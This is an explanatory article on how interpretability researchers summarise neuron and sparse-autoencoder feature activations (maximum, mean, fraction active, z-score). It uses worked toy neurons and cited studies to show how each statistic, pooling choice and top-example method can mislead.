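# Per-neuron activation statistics in interpretability: maximum, mean, fraction active and z-score, and how each can mislead

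## What is recorded from a neuron, and how do four numbers summarise it?

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one position in one of these lists, and a long-standing way to study a network is to find which inputs make a neuron's value large. Modern networks have too many neurons to inspect them all by hand, so researchers run the network over a dataset, reduce each neuron to a few numbers, and look closely only at the neurons whose numbers stand out. Four numbers are common: the neuron's highest value, its average value, the share of inputs on which it is active, and the z-score, which measures how far a value lies from what is normal for that neuron.

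Much of this work concerns language models, where "neuron" usually means one hidden unit of a feed-forward (MLP) layer. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token every neuron outputs one number, its activation. The activation depends on the token and on the text before it, so the word "bank" can give one value after "river" and another after "savings". *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) gives the activation as σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches the layer, w is a list of weights and b a constant, both learned in training, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The details inside the brackets matter little for the statistics, which only require that a neuron is a function from an input to one number.

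Running the model over a dataset produces a table of activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Gurnee and colleagues ran models over 100 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. One of those models, GPT2-medium, has 98,304 neurons, which makes nearly ten trillion activations, or about 20 terabytes at two bytes each. A maximum or a mean is useful because it reduces a whole column to a single number. Neither depends on the order of the rows, so neither identifies the tokens responsible. For that reason, researchers usually keep a neuron's top-activating examples (the inputs on which its activation is highest) next to its statistics.

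### ReLU neurons, gated neurons and sparse autoencoder features

The simplest choice of σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is therefore "active" when w·x + b is positive, and outputs exactly zero otherwise. GELU, which the GPT2 models use, and Swish are smooth versions of ReLU that dip slightly below zero; Swish never goes lower than about −0.28.

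Many newer models have gated neurons instead. A gated neuron has two lists of weights, computes two numbers from the same x, and multiplies them after passing one of them through a function such as Swish. In the variant known as SwiGLU,

activation = Swish(gate value) × input value, where Swish(s) = s / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

According to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), the Llama and OLMo models use SwiGLU, and Gemma uses a close relative, GeGLU. The product can be positive or negative. With a gate value of 2 and an input value of −3, Swish gives 1.76 and the activation is 1.76 × (−3), or about −5.3. If the gate value is −1 instead, Swish gives −0.27 and the activation is about +0.8. A positive activation can therefore come from two positive numbers or from two negative ones. The second kind tends to be small, because Swish never goes below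 about −0.28.

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active units out of many. These units are called features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so most features are at zero on any given token. In experiments published in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread in 2023, researchers decomposed a layer of 512 ReLU neurons into as many as 131,072 features, because they thought the layer probably represents more features than it has neurons. To find out what a feature stands for, people commonly look at the training examples on which it is active, as Google PAIR explains in its introduction to sparse autoencoders.

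Neurons remain useful to study alongside features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and that a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. A feature also yields one number per token, so the same formulas apply to it.

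### The formulas

Fix one neuron and let a₁, a₂, …, a_N be its activations on the N inputs of a dataset.

| Statistic | Formula |
|---|---|
| Maximum activation | M = the largest of a₁, …, a_N |
| Mean activation | μ = (1/N) Σ aᵢ |
| Standard deviation | σ = √[ (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − μ)² ] |
| Fraction active | f = (number of inputs with aᵢ > t) / N |
| z-score of an activation a | z = (a − μ) / σ |

From here on, σ denotes the standard deviation, not the nonlinear function. The standard deviation measures the typical distance of an activation from the mean and is used here mainly to calculate the z-score. The z-score expresses a particular activation's difference from the mean in standard deviations, so a z-score of 3 means three standard deviations above the mean.

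Computing the fraction active requires choosing a threshold t, which is often zero, though zero is a less natural choice for gated neurons. Computing the z-score requires choosing a baseline, the set of inputs used to calculate μ and σ, which may be the dataset containing the activation a or a different one. Unlike the other statistics, the z-score describes a single activation, so reporting one z-score per neuron also requires choosing which activation to score. A natural choice is the maximum, which gives (M − μ)/σ.

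The names of these statistics vary, sometimes confusingly. Gurnee and colleagues use "activation sparsity" for the fraction of activations above zero, so a neuron with high sparsity by their definition is active often.

### Four neurons over a million tokens

Suppose a model runs over 1,000,000 tokens, and consider four of its neurons. Neuron A outputs 2 on 100 tokens and 0 on all others. Neuron B outputs 2 on 100,000 tokens and 0 on all others. Neuron C outputs 10 on half of the tokens and 12 on the rest. Neuron D has the same activations as B except on one token, where B outputs 0 and D outputs 50. A neuron counts as active when its output is above zero, and its z-scores use the same million tokens as the baseline.

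| Neuron | Maximum | Mean | Fraction active | Standard deviation | z-score at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | about 100 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 |
| C | 12 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 50 | 0.20005 | 0.1 | 0.602 | about 83 |

Calculating the z-scores requires the standard deviation, σ. Its square, the variance, equals the mean of the squared activations minus the square of the mean. For A, the squared activations sum to 100 × 4 = 400, so their mean is 0.0004. The square of A's mean is negligible, so σ is the square root of 0.0004, or 0.02. The maximum is 1.9998 above the mean, which is about 100 standard deviations. For B, the mean square is 0.4 and the squared mean is 0.04, so the variance is 0.36 and σ is 0.6. The same output of 2 is therefore only 1.8/0.6 = 3 standard deviations above the mean. In D, the one large value adds 2,500 to a sum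 of squares of 400,000, which raises σ only from 0.600 to 0.602. That value is 49.8/0.602, or about 83, standard deviations above the mean.

Which neuron ranks highest depends on the statistic. By maximum, D comes first, then C, with A and B tied for last. By z-score, A is first, D is a close second, and C is last. By mean, C is first by a wide margin and A is last. Fraction active gives the same order as the mean here, although D beats B by only one token, a difference hidden by the table's rounding. The two orders can easily differ. A neuron that output 0.01 on every token would tie with C on fraction active, but its mean would be a twentieth of B's.

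A and B have the same maximum, so sorting by maximum doesn't separate them, although B is active a thousand times as often. B and D have the same activation on 999,999 of a million tokens, and their means differ by 0.00005, yet D's maximum is 25 times B's and its z-score is nearly 28 times B's. C is active on every token and has by far the highest mean, but its activation always stays within one standard deviation of that mean.

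### From tokens to texts

So far, the input has been a single token. Many questions are about whole texts, such as whether a neuron is more active on contracts than on recipes. A contract of 2,000 tokens produces 2,000 activations, while a recipe may produce 200. Comparing the two texts requires reducing each one's activations to a single number, which is called pooling. Pooling can take the maximum or mean of the activations, add them up, or count the tokens on which the activation exceeds a threshold.

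Neuron D illustrates the differences. Suppose the million tokens are divided into 1,000 texts of 1,000 tokens, each containing 100 of the tokens on which D outputs 2. An ordinary text then has a maximum of 2, a mean of 0.2 and a count of 100. The one text that also contains the activation of 50 has a maximum of 50, a mean of 0.25 and a count of 101. Pooling by maximum makes this text stand out from all the others, while pooling by count makes it look almost the same as them. Sums and counts grow with the length of a text, and a maximum can rise but not fall as a text gets longer, so none of these is a fair way to compare texts of very different lengths. A mean does not grow with length in this way, but *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) points out that a unit can reach the same mean by steady moderate activity or by an occasional large spike.

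Experiments do not consistently favour one pooling method. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared methods for models that rate how much a text is about environmental, social or governance matters. Maximum pooling was strongest on the social and governance tasks. On the environmental task, using only the last token's activations worked best, which is reasonable in a model where the last token has access to everything before it. According to the paper, the mean dilutes signals that appear on only a few tokens, while the maximum preserves them but is sensitive to outliers. *Latent Terms* (2026) used sparse autoencoder features as a vocabulary for document search and found that sums worked slightly but consistently better than maxima. According to the paper, this is probably because a maximum discards repeated weaker activations, which are useful evidence about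 what a document contains. So the better pooling method seems to depend on whether the evidence for a concept is concentrated in a few tokens or spread over many.

Counting again requires a threshold. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), which builds topic models from sparse autoencoder features, counts the tokens on which a feature exceeds the 80th percentile of its own nonzero activations. This gives each feature a threshold suited to its usual range. But the rule assumes that activations vary in strength. It would count no tokens for neuron B, whose nonzero activations are all exactly 2, because none exceeds the 80th percentile, which is also 2.

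Pooling also changes the four statistics, because each row of the table is now a text. A is active on 0.01% of tokens. After pooling by maximum, it is active on 10% of the 1,000 texts if its 100 active tokens all fall in different texts, and on 0.1% if they all fall in the same one. If B is active on 100 tokens of every text, its pooled value is 2 for every text, so its fraction active rises from 10% to 100%, its standard deviation falls to zero, and its z-score is undefined. A statement such as "this neuron is active 10% of the time" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the 10% refers to tokens or texts.

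### What a neuron browser displays

Most researchers see these numbers on a web page. The largest public collection of such pages is probably Neuronpedia, an open-source platform. Its page for each unit shows the unit's top activations, the output tokens it most promotes or suppresses, and its activation density (the platform's term for fraction active). Users can also test the unit on their own text. Neuronpedia developed around sparse autoencoder features, but in November 2026 it added 8.6 million feed-forward neurons from nine models, as its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced.

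A typical Neuronpedia page describes one feature from layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B. It lists a density of 0.136% and a language model's explanation that the feature concerns numerical data about performance. The page uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each from SlimPajama, a public text collection. That is about 3.1 million tokens, and if the density refers to them, the feature was active on some 4,300. For a feature of Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia lists 36,864 prompts of the same length from the Pile, so the densities on the two pages come from different text as well as different models. With prompts of only 128 tokens, a unit also cannot respond to something that happens 500 tokens into a document.

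According to Mechanistic Validity's *Implementational Mode*, part of an online guide to standards of evidence in interpretability, a mean or a fraction active describes a component's behaviour on a stated corpus. The guide requires a separate argument that the corpus is broad enough before extending the result to the component "in general". It also calls for checking that the numbers are stable across random subsamples.

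The statistics determine what users see first. In one of Neuronpedia's browsing views, users can sort features by frequency or by maximum and set a limit on density. Its search for the top features on each token also has a density filter because, according to Neuronpedia, some features fire too frequently. If the four neurons above were sorted by maximum, D would come first. With a density limit of 1%, only A would remain.

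A single row of statistics is not enough for gated neurons. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a browser that splits the record by sign. They ran OLMo-7B-0424 over slightly more than 20 million tokens, in 45,734 texts from the public collection Dolma. For each of the four sign combinations of gate value and input value, a neuron's page gives the frequency, the maximum, minimum and average activation, and 16 text examples. Each average covers only the tokens with that combination, so the neuron's overall mean is the sum of the four averages, each multiplied by its combination's frequency. A text can appear only once in a list of top examples, however many high activations it contains, which amounts to pooling each text's activations by maximum.

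Gerstner and Schütze's example is a neuron in the model's last layer whose output weights promote the word "again". On 67.7% of tokens its gate value is positive and its input value negative, so its activation is usually below zero. Its activations range from −5.12 to 3.48 over the whole dataset, and they found no obvious link to "again" at either extreme. They found the link in the 17.34% of cases where both values are negative. Activations in these cases reach at most 1.58, and the largest often occur where "again" is a plausible next word, such as after "once". A browser that kept only the neuron's highest and lowest activations would not have included them.

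## What does a neuron's maximum activation tell you?

A neuron's maximum activation means little on its own, but researchers commonly use it in two ways. They use it to find the neuron's top-activating examples, which they read to look for a common theme. They also express the neuron's other activations as multiples of it, such as half the maximum or ten times the maximum.

### Reading examples and setting a scale

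Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, used top-activating examples to describe all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran the model on a large collection of chats and web text, in excerpts of at most 95 tokens, and ranked the excerpts for each neuron by its highest activation on any token. A second language model was given 10 to 20 of the top excerpts, with the most active tokens highlighted, and wrote a description. A third model predicted the neuron's activations on new excerpts from the description alone, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. On neurons that people had also described, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. This comparison somewhat favours the automatic descriptions, because each was chosen as the best of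 25 candidates using the same kind of score.

Llama's neurons are gated, so Choi and colleagues kept separate lists for the most positive and the most negative activations. For one neuron, the positive list has phrases such as "Eastern Sierra" and "east coast", while the negative list is about places in the Pacific Northwest. Someone who looked only at the neuron's maximum activations would have missed the Pacific Northwest examples.

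The top examples also depend on how activations are pooled across positions. For image models, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the usual practice as ranking images by a feature's mean activation over all positions, which dilutes the effect of a small, strongly activating object.

Explainer models sometimes receive activations as numbers from 0 to 10, where 10 is the neuron's maximum. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) prints a prompt that uses such a scale and defines a value above 5 as strong firing. This scale works badly for neuron D from the previous section, because its single activation of 50 shrinks its ordinary activations of 2 to 2/50 × 10 = 0.4. That rounds to 0, while neuron B gets a 10 on the same tokens.

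Researchers also use the maximum as a scale for steering, which means setting a unit to a chosen value while the model runs to see how the output changes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) steered sparse autoencoder features of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was held at 10 times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. When a feature for errors in code was held at 3 times its maximum, the model reported an error in a correct program. With the same feature at −5 times its maximum, the model was given a program with a real bug and produced the output the program would have had without it. Multiples of the maximum are easier to interpret than raw values, because a raw value of 40 could be ordinary for one feature and extreme for another.

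### Why raw maxima are not comparable across neurons

A ReLU neuron with input weights w, bias b and output weights v contributes ReLU(w·x + b) × v to the output of its layer. Now multiply w and b by a positive number c, and divide v by c. Since ReLU(c × s) = c × ReLU(s) for any positive c,

ReLU(c(w·x + b)) × (v/c) = c × ReLU(w·x + b) × (v/c) = ReLU(w·x + b) × v.

The network gives the same output on every input, but the neuron's activations, including its maximum, are c times as large. With c = 25, neuron B's maximum would rise from 2 to 50 and tie with neuron D's. Training settles on a scale for each neuron, but nothing forces the scales to match. Sorting neurons by raw maximum therefore partly sorts them by a scale that has no effect on the model's output.

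The same rescaling works for gated neurons in the branch that does not pass through Swish. There, c can even be negative, which swaps the neuron's positive and negative activations without changing what the network computes. The sign of a gated neuron's activation therefore has no fixed meaning, which is another reason to look at both the maximum and the minimum. The rescaling is not exact for GELU neurons, because GELU(c × s) is not equal to c × GELU(s). Their maxima are still hard to compare, because one neuron may have much larger output weights than another.

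A simple correction is to multiply each activation by the length of the unit's output weight vector. Rescaling the unit multiplies its activation by c and divides that length by c, so the product, which is the size of the vector the unit adds, stays the same. Templeton and colleagues define their feature activations this way. They note that it also stops the autoencoder from reducing the training penalty on activity just by shrinking activations and enlarging output weights to match.

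Comparisons within a single neuron don't need the correction. Multiplying every activation by a positive constant c doesn't change the order of the inputs, so the top-activating examples stay the same. It also doesn't change the ratio of any activation to the maximum, so rescaling doesn't affect the 0–10 scale or the steering multiples. Both still depend on which dataset supplied the maximum.

### How the maximum grows with the dataset

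A larger dataset gives a neuron more chances to produce an unusually high value. How much this raises the maximum depends on how quickly high values become rare. Suppose a neuron's n activations in the dataset are independent and follow an exponential distribution of scale 1, so each has probability e⁻ˣ of exceeding x.

Sort the activations from smallest to largest. The smallest averages 1/n. An exponential distribution has no memory, which here means that the amounts by which the other n − 1 activations exceed the smallest one follow the same distribution as before. The gap between the smallest and the second smallest therefore averages 1/(n − 1), the next gap averages 1/(n − 2), and the last gap averages 1. Adding up all the gaps gives the expected maximum:

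E[M] = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58.

Such a neuron has an expected maximum of 14.4 over a million tokens and 21.3 over a billion. Every tenfold increase in the data adds 2.3, although the neuron has not changed. The expected maximum would be 15.5 on the 3.1 million tokens behind the Neuronpedia page described earlier, and 19.0 on the 100 million tokens that Gurnee and colleagues used. Steering at 5 times the maximum would mean an activation of about 72 with a million tokens and 107 with a billion.

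How often a neuron is active has a similar effect on its maximum. A neuron that is active on only 0.1% of a million tokens has 1,000 chances to reach a high value. With the same exponential distribution of strengths when active, its expected maximum is 7.5. If it were active on every token, its expected maximum would be 14.4, nearly twice as high, even though its average strength when active would be the same.

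How fast the maximum grows with more data depends on the distribution of activations. If a neuron's activations have an upper bound, the maximum eventually levels off. If the chance of exceeding x falls only as 1/x², a thousandfold increase in data multiplies the typical maximum by about 32. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so a million tokens usually provide fewer than a million separate chances to produce a high activation.

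High quantiles solve much of this problem. The 99.9th percentile is the value that 99.9% of activations do not exceed. For the exponential neuron it is ln 1000, or about 6.9, whatever the size of the dataset, and more data makes the estimate more precise. With a million tokens, the estimated percentile typically varies by about 0.03 from one dataset to another, compared with about 1.3 for the maximum. More data does not reduce the variation in the maximum.

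For neuron D, the 99.9th percentile is 2, the same as for neuron B, so the one token with an activation of 50 doesn't affect it. This is useful if the token is an anomaly, such as corrupted text, but misleading if it is the dataset's only example of what D detects. A percentile can also miss neurons that are rarely active. Neuron A is active on 0.01% of tokens, so its 99.9th percentile is 0. Taking the percentile over only the nonzero activations gives 2 for A, but this relies on just 100 values.

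Averaging the few highest activations fixes only some of the maximum's problems. For the exponential neuron, the mean of the top five varies about half as much as the maximum, but it grows just as fast with the dataset, from an expected 13.1 at a million tokens to 20.0 at a billion. A single token still dominates D's top-five mean, contributing 10 of the (50 + 4 × 2)/5 = 11.6.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

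The kind of text in a dataset can matter even more than the amount. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) by running BERT, an early language model, over 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. Each sentence began with a special marker whose final-layer values served as a summary of the sentence. Their "neurons" were the 768 values in that summary, not hidden units inside a feed-forward layer.

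In the Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most were about the meaning of songs. In the Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, they described characters taking a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. A reader who saw only one of these lists could have described the neuron confidently, and would have had no reason to expect the other two.

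Bolukbasi and colleagues then tested how common this was. Two people examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, or 80%, but in only 4 of 29 random sets, or 14%. High activation therefore selects sentences with something in common. But the annotators also examined the top-activating sentences for random directions, which are sums of all 768 neurons with random weights, and found patterns in 27 of 33 sets, or 82%. A readable list of top examples is therefore no evidence that a neuron is special, because random mixtures of neurons produce such lists about as often. Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

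Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, each corpus covers a narrow range of sentences. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from BERT's summary of it with high accuracy, so the corpora occupy largely separate regions of the space of possible summaries. The point where a neuron activates most in one region need not resemble the point where it activates most in another. Merging the corpora would not have fixed this. When they compared the top ten activations for pairs of corpora, the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, a merged top ten would have come entirely from one of the two corpora.

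The second cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be related, even if the direction has no meaning. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among a neuron's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two sets averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance and supports the explanation, but both values are low, so it doesn't show how much of the illusion comes from clustering.

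The third cause is that annotators see patterns that are not there. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets. Language models can be just as inconsistent when they act as annotators. For one Llama neuron, Choi and colleagues publish five machine-written descriptions with scores from 0.01 to 0.86. The best was about word fragments containing "ab", and the worst was about technical information and official documentation.

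A few strange sentences alone don't explain the BERT result, because the illusion persisted after Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest, and then the most distant 10%. Such sentences did appear often among the top activations. Among the Quora questions, the most distant 1% accounted for 48% of all top-ten places, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the top ten of 56 neurons.

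"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" also found that some neurons track the same words across four corpora. It sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single corpus, compared with 1.7% expected by chance, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four corpora at once, compared with almost none expected by chance. These regularities are hard to find by reading top examples.

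### Do newer models have the same problem?

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, ran a related test on sparse autoencoder features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. One language model described each feature from examples that activated it, and another scored the descriptions. The researchers repeated the process with different corpora (the Pile, web text, Wikipedia and computer code), with different random draws of examples from one corpus, and with reworded descriptions.

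They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that the scores are almost no guide to which features are well described. Rewording the descriptions gave values between 0.82 and 0.93 for two of the main scoring methods. Changing the corpus lowered the values to between 0.03 and 0.41, and drawing new examples from the same corpus lowered them to between −0.05 and 0.18. The ten best-scoring features on the Pile and the ten best on the web text overlapped less than chance would predict.

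Some of this instability may be harmless. A feature for a programming language should score differently on Wikipedia than on code, as van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge. The intraclass correlation would also be low if most features were described about equally well, because there would be few lasting differences to detect. But neither the Pile nor ordinary web text is specialised, and random draws from a single corpus differ only by chance, so much of the instability seems to be noise.

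In the BERT illusion, neuron 221's apparent meaning changed completely with the corpus, whereas van der Ben and colleagues found that the wording of their descriptions stayed similar while the scores changed. Sparse autoencoder features may have more stable meanings than positions in BERT's summary. The automatic similarity measures may also have been too coarse to detect important differences in wording.

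### Evidence that top activations are informative

The largest human test comes from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), who studied 767 units from nine image models with more than 1,900 participants in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it most and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new images activated it more strongly. With natural images as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they had learned something about the units.

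In that version of the task, the two new images also came from the extremes of the unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of the models with the same examples but less extreme test images. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile of activations and fell further at the 95th and 85th. The activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no sign that the highest ones formed a separate group with a different cause. High accuracy on the easy task did not reliably predict a small drop on the harder ones. Seeing the top images taught people what the very top of the range looks like, but this helped them much less with images just below it.

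Templeton and colleagues found a gentler decline for four features of Claude 3 Sonnet. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activating texts per feature matched the feature's description. The texts with the strongest activations almost always matched cleanly, and those with weaker activations did so less often. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues picked these four features because they were easy to interpret, so a typical feature may well do worse. Still, in the steering experiments the features had the expected effects on prompts where they were not normally active, which supports the descriptions in a way that reading examples cannot.

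Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, tested which statistic best predicts whether a unit is interpretable in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They studied sparse autoencoder features and measured interpretability by "clarity", the visual similarity of a feature's 20 top-activating images. On a separate set of test images, they compared clarity with the feature's mean activation on its top five images, its mean activation over the whole dataset, and the number of images on which it was active. The top-five mean correlated most strongly with clarity in the four CLIP models they tested, while the other two had weaker positive correlations. In the main analysis, on the training images of one model, mean activation on the top 20 images had a correlation of 0.75 with clarity.

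This is good evidence that features with higher top activations tend to have more coherent top images. The comparison across features is fair because Dreyer and colleagues fixed every feature's output weight vector at length 1, which prevents arbitrary rescaling of the activations. But clarity is computed only from top-activating images. A feature with 20 near-identical top images would score high on clarity even if it responded to something quite different at half its maximum. The CLIP result therefore supports using the top-five mean to find features with readable top examples, but it doesn't show whether those examples describe the rest of the feature's activity.

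### Explanations from the top and from the whole range

A neuron's top examples can miss most of its activation. Over a million tokens, a hypothetical neuron E outputs 10 on 100 tokens of legal text, 3 on 10,000 tokens of French, and 0 on everything else. Its 100 highest activations are all on legal text, so an explainer that reads only top examples will call it a legal neuron. Yet French accounts for 30,000 of the 31,000 units of total activation, or 97%.

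Scoring the description may not reveal the mistake. Choi and colleagues score descriptions on the 20 top-activating excerpts from held-out text and five random ones. If the French is concentrated in 1% of excerpts, about 95% of the time none of the five random excerpts will contain any, and the description "legal text" will get an excellent score. Choi and colleagues observed cases where the behaviour they wanted to explain depended on activations well below the top, and planned to extend their descriptions to cover them.

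Top examples are still a common choice. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) ranks a feature's stored examples by maximum activation and keeps up to 12 of them. In each example, it marks the most active token and any stretch of tokens that reaches 60% of that example's maximum. This shows more of the activity within a text, but it doesn't reveal activity in a French text if the ranking has already excluded that text.

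Other methods include weaker activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer up to ten top examples plus five from each quartile of the feature's nonzero activations. For neuron E, the lower three quartiles contain only French, and 100 of the 2,525 tokens in the top quartile are legal. The explainer would almost certainly see both French and legal text.

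In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) divide a feature's activations into 20 bins and draw 100 examples. They give each activation a weight of 1/n⁰·⁹, where n is the number of activations in its bin, so a bin's total weight is n⁰·¹. A bin with 10,000 activations has only twice the weight of a bin with 10, instead of 1,000 times as much. Strong activations, which are usually rare, are therefore well represented in the sample, and so are weaker ones.

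Golimblevskaia and colleagues use this method for units trained to be sparse and to have one meaning each. They consider top examples a sensible choice for ordinary feed-forward neurons, whose activations are often noisy. Templeton and colleagues also expect very weak feature activations to carry little meaning, and report that setting them to zero can make features more specific with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. Including the whole range can therefore add noise as well as reveal meanings that the top examples miss, and a mixed set of examples may lead an explainer to write a description too vague to be useful. To avoid this, Golimblevskaia and colleagues group the examples by which earlier parts of the model caused the activation, have the explainer describe each group separately, and then combine the descriptions. For neuron E, a method like this could produce "legal text, and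 more weakly French", whereas a single mixed list might produce "formal language".

Testing an explanation across a neuron's whole activation range is useful even if the explanation was based only on the top activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests each description on up to 50 activating examples spread across the quartiles and on 50 random inactive ones. It also uses a harder set of examples, in which the feature is inactive but another feature with similar output weights is active. In a test across the whole range, the description "legal text" would fail on most of neuron E's activating examples, because they are in French.

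## What does a neuron's mean activation tell you?

The mean averages a neuron's activation over every token, so frequent weak activations contribute to it as well as the peaks. Neuron E from the previous section has its maximum on legal text, but its mean of 0.031 comes almost entirely from French text. The mean also stabilizes as the dataset grows, while the maximum often keeps rising. The mean's main weakness is that it combines how often a neuron is active and how strongly into one number.

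### How often times how strongly

Take a neuron that never goes below zero and is active, meaning above zero, on n of N tokens. The other tokens add nothing to the sum, so

μ = (1/N) Σ aᵢ = (n/N) × (1/n) Σ aᵢ = f × m,

where f is the fraction active and m is the neuron's mean when active. Neuron B outputs 2 on 10% of tokens, so its mean is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Now let neuron F output 20 on 1% of tokens, and let neuron G output 0.4 on half of them. Both also have a mean of 0.2. F could be a detector for something rare and G could not, but a ranking by mean puts them level.

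Reporting f next to the mean solves this, because readers can then calculate m as μ/f. This only works if the activation threshold is zero. With a higher threshold, activations below it still count towards μ but not towards f or m. Even then, m can hide differences between kinds of input. Neuron E outputs 3 on French and 10 on legal text, but its mean when active is 31,000/10,100, or about 3.07, which gives almost no sign of the stronger response to legal text.

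A neuron's mean activation multiplied by its output weight vector is exactly the average vector that the neuron adds to its layer's output. Neuron C, which outputs 10 or 12, mostly adds a constant that the layer's bias could have supplied. This is why researchers testing a neuron's effect often replace its activation with the mean instead of zero.

Even over a million tokens, the mean can be imprecise for a neuron that rarely activates. If tokens were independent, the typical error in the mean of a rare on/off neuron would be about 1/√n of its value, where n is the number of active tokens. The error would be about 10% for neuron A, which has 100 active tokens, and 0.3% for B, which has 100,000.

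### When positive and negative activations cancel

The product formula fails for gated neurons, whose activations can be negative. Llama has such neurons, and so do DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). If neuron H outputs 4 on 10% of tokens, −4 on another 10%, and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0, the same as a dead neuron's.

Let P be the sum of the positive activations divided by N, and let Q be the sum of the absolute values of the negative activations divided by N. The mean is P − Q, and the mean of absolute values is P + Q. For H, P and Q are both 0.4, so the mean is 0 and the mean of absolute values is 0.8. Storing P and Q takes one more number per neuron than storing either mean alone, and both means can be computed from them.

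The mean of absolute values is suited to measuring how much a neuron contributes overall, in either direction. It also stays the same under the rescaling that swaps the signs of a gated neuron's activations without changing what the network computes. The mean when active is better for measuring how strongly a neuron responds when it does respond, because it doesn't depend on how often that happens. For a gated neuron, this mean should be computed separately for positive and negative activations, or the two will cancel again. It also needs an activity threshold above zero, because the product of two branches is rarely exactly zero.

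Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, rank neurons by their mean absolute activation on texts of one class, reasoning that strongly negative values also carry information. They call this ranking "max activation", although it uses a mean. In GPT-2, the top 30% of neurons for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%, whereas random sets would overlap by about 30%. Haider and colleagues take the overlap as evidence that single neurons encode several concepts. But the overlap could also come from neurons like C, whose output is always large. Such neurons rank high for every class because a mean of absolute values measures how large the activations are, not how much they vary.

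### How a few tokens can dominate

Suppose neuron B also output 200 on the first token of every excerpt, and behaved as before on all other tokens, where its mean is 0.2 and its standard deviation 0.6. In excerpts of 128 tokens, the first token is less than 1% of the data. Yet the mean rises to (200 + 127 × 0.2)/128, or about 1.76, which is nearly nine times what it was, and the standard deviation rises to 17.6, which is 29 times what it was. The standard deviation grows more because it is calculated from squared distances from the mean.

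An ordinary activation of 2 used to lie 3 standard deviations above the mean but now lies only about 0.01 standard deviations above it, so the statistics barely reflect the neuron's normal behaviour. They also depend on the length of the excerpts. With excerpts of 1,024 tokens, the mean would be 0.40 and the standard deviation 6.3, even though the neuron and the kind of text were the same.

### Very large activations in current models

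Real language models behave strangely on the first token. The best-documented cases are in the hidden state, the list of numbers that represents a token between layers. Each layer adds its output to this list. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few of these numbers can be up to 100,000 times larger than others and stay nearly constant whatever the input. In LLaMA2-7B, these values occur at two fixed positions in the list, and only on the starting token and the first full stop or newline.

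The token's identity matters little. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed every token in the vocabulary first in the input of seven Llama and Qwen models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens produced the extreme values in first position, but they rarely did so in later positions. This happens because the first token has no earlier text to draw on. Attention normally mixes in information from earlier tokens, but it applies the same linear map to the first token in every prompt. This pushes the token's representation in a direction that an early feed-forward layer amplifies.

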